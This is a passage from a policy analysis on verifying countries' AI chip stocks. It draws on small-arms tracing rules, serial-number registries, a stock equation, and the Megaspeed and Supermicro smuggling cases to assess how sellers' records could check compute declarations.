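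Records of this kind can also show the earlier part of a route. In work for *The New York Times*, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to have imported servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. Heading 8471 alone would not have distinguished these servers from other computers.

The largest search so far seems to be the one C4ADS published in September 2026. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that companies had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $22,500 to $30,400 per chip, the shipments contained about 440 to 600 chips.

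C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Known cases support this. One purchase by Hao Global from Lenovo was worth $10.8 million, four-fifths of the value of all 50 shipments, and a courier flew those boards from New York to Hong Kong through Singapore, outside the three countries that C4ADS listed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American scrutiny, alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of at least 290,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. 600 chips would be about 0.2 percent of that.

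The 50 shipments are also an unusual sample, because their shippers wrote down what they were sending. Some may have been careless, and others may have seen no need to lie if exporting the goods broke American rules but not those of the country they were leaving. A trader who called the same goods "computer parts" would not appear in the results. Shipment records can therefore show that a route exists and which companies use it, but the number of cases found is a poor guide to how many chips took it.

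Governments could learn much more than outside researchers, because their customs offices hold every declaration and can inspect the goods. If Taiwan and Malaysia exchanged declarations for AI servers, officials could match them by seller, buyer, date and model. Tracking the servers after they reached Malaysia would be harder. If a Malaysian company received 100 H100s in March and exported 100 H100s in June, the declarations would not show whether these were the same chips unless the shippers had listed their serial numbers.

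## Serial numbers, from small arms to AI chips

With serial numbers, officials can check whether two reports describe the same items as well as the same quantity. Arms registers give only quantities. Governments trace individual small arms under separate UN rules from 2005, and researchers have proposed something similar for AI chips.

### Two lists with the same total

Suppose that a chipmaker's delivery note and a buyer's inventory each list ten chips.

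| Supplier's list | Buyer's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4101 | 4101 | Match |
| 4102 | 4102 | Match |
| 4103 | 4103 | Match |
| 4104 | 4104 | Match |
| 4105 | 4105 | Match |
| 4106 | 4106 | Match |
| 4107 | Not listed | Unmatched |
| 4108 | 4108 | Match |
| 4109 | 4109 | Match |
| 4110 | 4110 | Match |
| Not listed | 6233 | Unmatched |

The totals are equal, but chip 4107 appears only on the supplier's list and chip 6233 only on the buyer's. In general, if the supplier lists *S* items, the buyer lists *B*, and *m* items appear on both lists, the supplier has *S* − *m* unmatched entries and the buyer has *B* − *m*. Comparing totals gives only *S* − *B*, which does not depend on *m*, so equal totals cannot be used to determine how many items match.

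The two unmatched entries may have an innocent explanation. The chipmaker may have replaced a faulty 4107 with 6233 under warranty without updating the delivery note, or the buyer may have sold 4107 and bought 6233 from someone else. Officials can find out by looking up the numbers. If the chipmaker's records show that it sold 6233 to a company in another country, they know whom to ask next, which they couldn't learn from a difference between two totals. Matching lists also removes the need for a tolerance like Wezeman's 25 percent, because each number either appears on both lists or doesn't.

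### How states mark and trace small arms

The rules for small arms are in the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, which diplomats call the International Tracing Instrument. UN members adopted it in December 2005 as a political commitment, not a treaty. It covers weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, from pistols to mortars of less than 100 mm.

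Each weapon should receive a unique mark when it is made, giving the manufacturer, the country of manufacture and a serial number. States may instead use a code of simple symbols and numbers if other states can recognize the country of manufacture from it. The mark should be readable without special equipment and placed on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon, such as the frame or receiver. States are also meant to put a simple mark on imported weapons showing the importing country and, where possible, the year of import. But they promised to require this only "to the extent possible", and Britain, for example, did not require it in 2016.

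The marks are useful only if someone has kept the matching records. States agreed to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20. When a company closes, its records should go to the state. National laws do not always meet these standards. Greece told the UN that its minimum for manufacturing records was 20 years.

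A trace starts when a state finds a weapon that it considers illicit. If police found a smuggled rifle, they would normally proceed as follows:

1. They record the rifle's type, calibre and marks, since they must identify it uniquely before they can ask anyone about it.
2. They search their own country's records, in case the rifle went missing after lawful manufacture or import there. IANSA's *Towards BMS7* (2021), a briefing by an international network of campaigners against gun violence, puts this search before any request abroad.
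3. If they suspect that smugglers brought the rifle in, their government sends a request to the country that made it or last imported it. The request must explain why the rifle is illicit, describe its marks and state how the government will use the answer.
4. The other government looks up who received the rifle. If it went abroad, the police repeat the request to the next country.
5. The trace ends, if the records hold out, with the last lawful owner.

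The last step matters most because it shows where the rifle left the legal trade. The Small Arms Survey (2009), a research centre in Geneva, calls it the "often elusive" goal of tracing.

Import marks shorten the chain of records that investigators must follow. Suppose a rifle passed through four lawful holders, each with an 80 percent chance of still having the record. A trace from the manufacturer would succeed 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the time. If an import mark let investigators start at the third holder, the chance would rise to 0.8², or 64 percent. The Small Arms Survey (2006) describes the lack of mandatory import marks as a key weakness of the Instrument.

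Governments may also delay or refuse an answer for accepted reasons, including a continuing criminal investigation, confidentiality laws and national security. A government that does so must tell the requesting state why, and that state can ask for clarification. The requesting state must respect any limits on how it uses the information.

### The Firearms Protocol

The Firearms Protocol, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2001, is a treaty on the illegal manufacture and trade of firearms. It is stricter than the Tracing Instrument on import marks but weaker on records and on sales between governments.

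| | Firearms Protocol | Tracing Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Treaty, binding on its parties | Political commitment by UN members |
| Import marks | Required | Required "to the extent possible" |
| Minimum time for keeping records | 10 years | 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest |
| Transactions between states | Exempt | Included |
| Ammunition | Included | Not included |

The exemption matters because governments sell many military weapons directly to other governments. A rifle that one army sold to another in 1995 could be outside the Protocol. Even if the sale was commercial, the Protocol would have allowed the seller to destroy the record in 2005. A state that applies both sets of rules has to mark its imports and keep the records for longer.

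### How often traces succeed

There seems to be no worldwide figure for the share of tracing requests that governments answer, or for the share of weapons that investigators trace to the last lawful owner. This is partly because the Instrument doesn't call for states to count requests or replies. It calls for them to report on their work every two years, but to describe their experience of tracing only "where appropriate".

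The few available numbers measure whether a trace could begin. The Small Arms Survey examined UN agencies' records of weapons in several countries. In the Republic of Congo, the UN Development Programme recorded 1,308 weapons in 2006, and the Survey classed none of them as traceable. This figure comes from a single programme 20 years ago, and it may reflect poor note-taking as much as missing marks. If an official writes "assault rifle" and leaves out the serial number, the weapon can't be traced from the record. The Survey argued that weapons can be good evidence of illicit trade only if organizations record them fully and states and companies cooperate.

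Someone may also have removed the marks deliberately. *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood 2023) describes 126 firearms, mostly of the Kalashnikov type, from which local people had removed serial numbers and factory marks. Conflict Armament Research, an organization that documents weapons in war zones, found them over ten years in a country that Henwood does not name. The count does not show how common the practice is, because Henwood's summary does not give the number of intact weapons the investigators found.

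The General Assembly asked UNODA to study the problem. According to UNODA's *Call for Interviews* (2025), Conflict Armament Research did the work, interviewing manufacturers and forensic examiners, while UNODA surveyed governments. The study appeared in October 2026 in the same series as UNODA's *The Global Reported Arms Trade* (2023), a guide to filling in returns for the UN Register. UNODA describes it as the first analysis of the subject commissioned by the United Nations. It covers how common the removal of marks is, how this varies by region, and methods of prevention and recovery. Governments still needed such a study 21 years after adopting the Instrument, which suggests they had measured little of the problem.

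Newer weapons add to the difficulty. According to UNIDIR, a group of UN technical experts is considering plastic frames, 3D-printed weapons and modular weapons, which let owners swap major parts. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in Global Issues' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns* (2026) that weapons are harder to trace when traffickers move them in pieces.

### The identifiers that AI hardware already has

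An AI chip, the circuit board that carries it and the server around them can each have an identifier.

| Item | Identifier | Who has it first | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Secret cryptographic key stored in the hardware | Chipmaker | Officials can check it only when the chip is running |
| Board | Serial number on a label, which software can often read too | Chipmaker or board maker | Someone can copy a label |
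| Server | Serial number on the case | Server maker | It stays the same if someone replaces the chips inside |

Nvidia's management software can read the board serial numbers of the company's data center products, so an operator can list thousands of boards without opening a server. But an inspector cannot fully rely on such a list, because the operator controls the computer that produces it.

A chip's cryptographic key gives better evidence of its identity than its serial number. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against information from the chipmaker. A replica with a copied label could not produce a valid signature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming them with the key. The same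 keys could support remote checks of a chip's location.

In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. The prosecutors allege that the smugglers deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that bore the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. If the allegation is true, both the count and the serial numbers could have matched the records while the real servers were in China, and inspectors would have needed to switch the machines on to detect the replicas.

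### Who has the lists

Server makers have sales records and can list which boards they put in which machine, and data center operators normally have inventories. Distributors and resellers may handle the chips in between. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors but a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. They conclude that following every chip's paper trail would not be feasible and propose tracing a random sample instead.

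The US government has only part of this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, receives quantities and buyers' names in licence applications and export filings. From these, BIS can tell how many chips companies have sent to a customer over time, but not how many the customer still has. BIS does not generally require companies to keep inventory logs, except for a group of foreign data centers it has approved in advance, which must keep them and report twice a year.

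### What a chip registry would record

Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a research organization that studies AI policy, examined a possible American registry. Chipmakers would register each high-end chip when they made it, and owners would report later transfers. Registering new chips looked fairly easy, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market and the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. That share excludes chips that cloud companies design for themselves, so a registry of all AI chips would need more participants.

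Reporting transfers between foreign companies looked much harder. The United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the surveillance and thought BIS lacked the money to run the scheme.

Avellar and Grunewald's registry would list serial numbers and owners for American exports and, if other governments cooperated, for re-exports. BIS could pick numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrived in time was probably in the country when the request went out. Embassy and consulate staff would need secure storage and training to recognize replicas and swapped labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion,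 such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Random requests are practical because a small sample can test a long list. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a list of 200,000 chips, this gives:

| Share missing | Chips missing | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
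| 10% | 20,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 2,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 200 | About 3,000 |

Sampling, however, tests only the chips on the list. A state that had obtained 50,000 unregistered chips could return every chip BIS asked for. Finding the unregistered chips would require another record, such as the supplier's list of what it had made and sold.

Both parties to a sale should have to confirm it. If the registry accepted the seller's report alone, a smuggler could assign chips to a company that never received them. If the buyer also had to confirm each serial number, the registry would have a mirror report for every chip transferred. A sale reported by only one side would then show up as unconfirmed, though the registry would still miss a sale that neither side reported.

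The small arms rules suggest an alternative to a central registry. Each state could keep its own records and answer requests about particular serial numbers, with limits on who may see the answers. Governments and chipmakers that refused to disclose all their customers might accept this more readily. But a trace can begin only after someone has found the weapon or chip. Police regularly seize illegal guns, whereas inspectors may never find the chips in a secret data center.

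### Where chips are easier to track

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than small arms in several ways. A few companies make nearly all of them, while many countries have firearms factories and some people make guns at home. The chips also leave the factory with machine-readable numbers, and their makers have recent sales records. Chips become outdated within several years, so a registry would not depend on 30-year-old paper files.

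The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to track, because recording every sale would add very little to it. Companies already watch such equipment closely. An owner who wants a free replacement for a faulty board normally has to give the maker the board's serial number, which also lets the maker occasionally check where its products have gone.

### Where chips are harder to track

Operators can move boards from one server to another, much as the owner of a modular weapon can exchange its parts. If a registry listed only servers, someone could empty a machine and leave its entry unchanged. The registry could instead follow the Tracing Instrument's rule for firearms, which attaches the main identity to the part that the weapon cannot work without. For AI hardware that part is the chip, and the registry could link the chip's key to the serial number of the board. If the registry listed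 the site instead of the server, operators would not need to report every move inside a building.

Repairs change the list even when nobody has sold anything. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent each year. At that rate, a country with 200,000 chips would replace about 900 a year. If owners did not report these replacements, a random check of 300 chips would include at least one replaced that year about three times in four, and honest owners would often come under suspicion. The registry would need to link the old serial number to the new one and record what happened to the faulty board, which the maker might repair and send to another customer.

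Scrapping is the easiest entry to falsify, because the owner may be the only party that reports it. Suppose the country with 200,000 chips really lost 900 a year but reported 1,800. After five years it would have 4,500 working chips no longer on the list. Inspectors might not find the higher figure suspicious, since the 0.45 percent annual loss rate comes from one center and machines elsewhere may fail more often. A recycler's report of the serial numbers it received would be a second record, and inspectors could ask to see some of the chips before the recycler destroyed them.

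## Checking a country's chip declaration against chipmakers' sales records

To check a compute declaration against sales records, officials must first use years of delivery records to work out how many chips the country should have. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do the same with uranium and plutonium, and they call the difference between the recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for".

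### The stock equation

The calculation has two steps:

expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − re-exports − retirements

discrepancy = expected stock − declared stock

Deliveries include chips from the country's own factories as well as imports. Retirements are broken or scrapped chips. Suppose a country declared 100,000 AI chips at the end of one year and 144,000 at the end of the next.

| Term | Chips | Who supplies the figure |
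|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | The government, in its previous declaration |
| Deliveries | +60,000 | Suppliers |
| Re-exports | −8,000 | Exporters in the country and its customs office |
| Retirements | −2,000 | Owners and recyclers |
| Expected stock | 150,000 | |
| Declared stock | 144,000 | The government, in its new declaration |
| Discrepancy | 6,000 | |

A discrepancy of 6,000 means the records show 6,000 more chips in the country than the government has declared. A negative discrepancy means the government has declared more chips than the records show, perhaps because a seller left out a delivery or a company bought used chips from a country outside the agreement.

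Suppliers provide only one of the four terms in the expected stock. If the government overstated re-exports by 4,000 and retirements by 2,000, the expected stock would fall to 144,000 and the discrepancy would disappear, even though 6,000 undeclared chips were still in use. Other governments could catch the false re-exports, since the supposed destination would have no record of the chips arriving. The false retirements would be harder to catch, because retirements often have no mirror report.

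The equation also cannot reveal chips that a government hid before its first declaration. If the country in the example really had 120,000 chips at the start but declared 100,000, every later calculation would begin 20,000 too low, and the two sides of the equation could still match indefinitely. Suppliers could correct much of this error by reporting past sales as well as new ones. If an agreement covered only the H100 and later chips, their reports would have to go back to 2022, when the opening stock would be zero.

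### A shortfall without a missing chip

An honest government's declaration would also differ from suppliers' records if the government counted installed chips while suppliers counted deliveries. Suppose a country starts with 100,000 installed chips and none in storage, its operators take exactly one quarter to install each delivery, and no chips leave or break.

| Quarter | Delivered | Expected stock | Installed and declared | Discrepancy |
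|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 125,000 | 110,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 145,000 | 125,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 175,000 | 145,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 175,000 | 175,000 | 0 |

The discrepancy triples within a year even though nobody has hidden anything. It always equals the latest quarter's deliveries, so it grows when the country buys faster and disappears only when the country stops buying.

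An observer who knew the delay between delivery and installation could allow for it. If the government had sent 5,000 of the third quarter's chips to a secret site, the discrepancy at the end of the fourth quarter would be 35,000, which is 5,000 more than the latest deliveries could explain. But the government could reply that some of its sites take two quarters to install chips, in which case a discrepancy of up to 50,000 would be normal. Inspectors would then have to count the uninstalled chips. Governments could avoid most of these arguments by declaring chips on receipt.

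### Where the chipmaker loses sight of the chip

A few companies make most of the chips, but they often don't deliver them to the users themselves, so the deliveries term is harder to fill in than it looks. Suppose a chipmaker sells 8,000 chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into 1,000 servers and sells those to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells 600 servers to a cloud company in Malaysia, 300 to a reseller in Thailand and 100 to a bank in Singapore.

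| Firm | What it records | Where its report would place the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Serial numbers of the boards, and the server maker that bought them | Taiwan 8,000 |
| Server maker | Which boards went into which server, and the distributor's address | Singapore 8,000 |
| Distributor | Serial numbers of the servers, and its three customers | Malaysia 4,800, Thailand 2,400, Singapore 800 |
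| Cloud company | Its purchase invoice and the site it chose | Malaysia 4,800 |
| Data center operator | The rack, power supply and network connection of each server | Malaysia 4,800 |

Only the distributor's report assigns all 8,000 chips to the countries of their buyers, and even that will be wrong if the Thai reseller sells its servers abroad. Adding up every firm's report would count most chips several times, so a register would have to count deliveries using the last known seller's report and use the earlier reports to check the totals. Each firm's report could also be compared with those of its suppliers and customers. If the server maker had bought 8,000 chips but sold servers containing only 7,200, the register's staff would know to ask it about the other 800.

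In this example the chipmaker has a first-hand record of only the first sale. Tom's Hardware notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once companies ship them inside complete servers. The chipmaker may learn more about large orders. Epoch AI quotes a news report that a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order among the alleged smuggling cases.

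For smaller customers, the chipmaker depends on its partners. According to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up in China*, when the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, Nvidia came under pressure to have Dell and Supermicro spot-check buyers in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling told the news site The Information that they had so far got past Supermicro's inspections.

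A server maker's own records may identify only the first buyer. In one case, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, looked up the serial numbers and found that it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 as a sample, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Its records did not show where the rack went after the Malaysian customer, so it asked the customer to explain.

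The Malaysian government knew less than Gigabyte did. On 30 November 2026, the day Gigabyte gave its account, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its background checks on them, so that the authorities could watch for re-exports. Malaysia had no specific law against re-exporting the chips. Even an honest government in that position could not have filed a reliable compute declaration.

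### The Megaspeed gap

The closest thing to a real test of the stock equation involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that began business in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation that compared Megaspeed's imports with the equipment at its data centers. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that the import figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, which showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. According to a passage of Bloomberg's report quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia staff had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites that held the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

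Because Megaspeed was a new company, its opening stock was zero. If re-exports and retirements were also zero, the expected stock was 136,000 and the discrepancy was 50,000, or 37 percent of everything it had imported. Retirements could explain very little, since the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45 percent a year, would account for only about 600 chips. The other explanations need more attention:

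| Explanation | How it would produce the gap | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Late installation | Chips were in storage or at unfinished sites when Nvidia made its count | Inspection of warehouses |
| Different dates | Nvidia counted before the last shipments arrived | Delivery dates |
| Double entry | Servers that moved between Malaysia and Indonesia appeared as imports in both | Serial numbers |
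| Other owners | Nvidia's figure covered only equipment that Megaspeed owned, and some imports belonged to others | Sales and leasing contracts |
| Lawful re-export | Megaspeed sold chips to buyers in permitted countries | Export declarations and the buyers' records |
| Diversion | Megaspeed or someone else sent the chips to China | Discovery of the chips there |

Late installation is a more plausible explanation than the size of the gap suggests. In the invented example, 30,000 of the 175,000 chips, or 17 percent, were waiting for installation at the end of the fourth quarter. A new company, without the opening stock of 100,000, would have had 30,000 of 75,000 waiting, or 40 percent. A fast-growing cloud company that took a quarter to install its chips could have a gap as large as Megaspeed's without having lost any.

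Nvidia replied that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times, that all the chips were there, and that it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed said it complied with the laws of every relevant country, including American export controls, and that Bloomberg's article could mislead readers. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Nvidia's reply is hard to reconcile with its catalogue of 86,000 chips unless one of the innocent explanations is right. A list of sites with the number of chips at each would have shown which one.

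American officials were already suspicious of Megaspeed before the Bloomberg report. In September 2024 an official from BIS, the export control office, visited one of its data centers in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to an Arabic-language summary of a *New York Times* report. The officials feared that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the visit, though they had no firm proof that any chips had gone to China. Unopened boxes could mean either late installation or planned diversion, and officials could not tell which from a single visit. They probably could have found out by returning with a list of the serial numbers on the boxes.

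Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) describes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the following month. The investigators requested this supplier-side report on one customer about a year after opening the case.

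Several findings from 2026 make diversion more likely without settling the question:

- Indonesian police, acting on a request from the FBI, searched premises of Megaspeed's local company and found server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked, but no chips. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) attributes this to an unnamed senior official, who said that investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China.
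- The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November. Its rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.
- Reuters saw internal documents recording $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, they do not show that any hardware reached China.
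- The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents linked the rack in Shanghai to a data center associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte did not name its Malaysian customer, and the rack's 72 chips would be about 0.1 percent of the gap.

The contracts are worth almost three times the $4.6 billion of recorded imports, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the documents include customers' deposits, loans and data center agreements, and some of the contracts may never have led to a delivery. Like an arms export licence, a contract shows what the parties intended.

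Megaspeed has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Until an audit matches the imports with the chips on site, the 50,000 remains a discrepancy that either side might be able to explain. The comparison gave investigators and journalists a number to ask about, but getting even this far with one company took a year or more of searches, subpoenas and leaks. An agreement between governments would have to resolve such gaps for whole countries.

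### A recorded buyer who was not the user

In the Megaspeed case, two records disagreed and both may have been made honestly. But in the case of the server maker Supermicro, American prosecutors allege that the sales record named a buyer who never meant to keep the goods. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, prosecutors say the three and others caused the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian firm, called "Company-1" in court papers, intending the servers to go to China.

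Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. Brokers then allegedly sent them to Chinese buyers in unmarked boxes. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors also say that Company-1 could not store or use the servers it was buying and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips.

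A report of these sales by Supermicro would have named Company-1 and its country, and Company-1's purchase records would have matched. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI chips*, reports that the defendants and Company-1 executives allegedly gave Supermicro false documents. Two of the defendants allegedly set up the non-working replicas in a rented warehouse, and Sun allegedly sent photographs of them to one auditor, who was out at entertainment paid for by Company-1.

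If the country where Company-1 was based had copied the company's inventory into a compute declaration, the stock equation would have balanced even though tens of thousands of chips were missing. Inspectors could have found the shortfall only by verifying the servers' identities or by checking whether Company-1 had a data center. With servers and cooling, 80,000 chips of this kind would need about 100 megawatts of power, and the lack of such a supply would be hard to hide.

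A supplier's report is a good check on a government that wants to conceal its chips, but a poor one if people at the supplier are helping the buyer. In this case, Liaw sat on Supermicro's board, and prosecutors say Chang ran its Taiwan office, so the company's records passed through people who allegedly wanted them to be wrong. Nvidia's records of its sales to Supermicro would not have revealed the problem, because Supermicro did buy the chips.

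Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives September 2027 as his sentencing date. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and Chang had not appeared in court by October. The judge had set a court date of 2 November 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it is cooperating. In August, the company said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea supports the claim that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

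### What sellers report now

No chipmaker or server maker reports its sales to an international body. Existing reports, and those that American lawmakers and companies plan, go to the US government, which designed them to enforce its own export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows companies to apply, case by case, for licences to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. An applicant must state how many units of the model it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. Its total shipments of that model to China and Macau may not exceed half that number, so a company that had shipped 400,000 units to those US customers could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

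The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips before export, and applicants must list any remote users based in China or several other countries. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. A treaty body could use the same kinds of data, but the unit count covers only one model at a time and omits sales to other countries.

Later chip licensing records raise the same problem as Arms Trade Treaty reports, because authorized exports can differ from actual ones. In November 2026 a congressional committee chairman published the records, which show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In May the companies had not yet delivered any of these chips, so a register of licences would have included almost 880,000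 chips that a register of deliveries left out. Nvidia says that it later stopped sending H200s to China.

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have given the government more data on chip exports. From May 2025, it would have required licences for many more countries, as well as notices to the government about some shipments that needed no licence. The Trump administration scrapped the framework before exporters had to comply, so the notices never provided any data.

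Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send the most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Their applications to BIS should list the intended buyers and quantities. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt. The licence data would therefore omit chips that Microsoft or Google installs in Malaysia, and anyone who used those data for the deliveries term would underestimate the country's stock.

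### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialize in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* describes the software as a tool for Commerce Department audits that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery.

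That is fewer chips than Megaspeed alone had imported by the end of 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to customers that did not comply. The software could still provide a count of chips in their present location, which sales records lack. If the Malaysian sites together reported 90,000 chips and the stock equation gave 100,000, inspectors would need to look for only 10,000.

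A location check can rest on physics instead of the customer's word. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = (response time × speed of light) / 2

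If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Shanghai, which is more than 3,500 kilometres away. A slow reply, however, could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, and a chip in a box or on an isolated network sends no reply. Inspectors could therefore count the chips that replied promptly as present, but they could not assume the others were missing.

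### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. According to Infobae's article *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), a company could satisfy the bill through site inspections, sworn statements, or signals from the chips.

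These methods would provide very different evidence for a compute declaration. A buyer's sworn statement adds little to the buyer's own inventory, and the allegations in the Supermicro case show how someone can stage an inspection. Signals are the hardest to evade, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found they were also the cheapest option. Given the choice, many companies might still prefer paperwork, because it would not require them to connect their chips to anyone else's server.

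The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement in November made it harder to argue that the requirements were infeasible, at least for chips in data centers willing to run the software.

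By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval lawmakers needed to put it in the final text. Congress still had to pass that text, as it has passed every annual defence bill for more than half a century. Even if it did, the act would take effect through rules the Commerce Department had yet to write, which would determine how much weight a sworn statement carries.

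### What treaty proposals would ask of sellers

Proposals for international agreements go further than these American measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization behind Scher and Thiergart's study, put their idea of tracking chips from the factory into treaty language in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, an international body would monitor new AI chips through production, sale, transfer and installation. Owners could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together only in facilities that the body monitored. Two ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each would reach that limit.

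Under such a treaty, the body would see the chips leave the factory, so it would not have to rely on the seller's report of how many were made. Sellers would still have to report each later transfer. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues focuses on the harder problem of verifying what data centers compute, but any such check depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

Governments could start much smaller, with a quarterly report from every company that sells AI servers or loose AI chips. For the stock equation, each entry would need the chip model, the number of chips, the buyer, the address where the buyer will install them, and the delivery date. The report would also need to include returns and warranty replacements, since a returned chip that nobody subtracts would look like a hidden one. Serial numbers would let officials match individual chips, but the totals would be useful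 without them.

### Commercial secrecy

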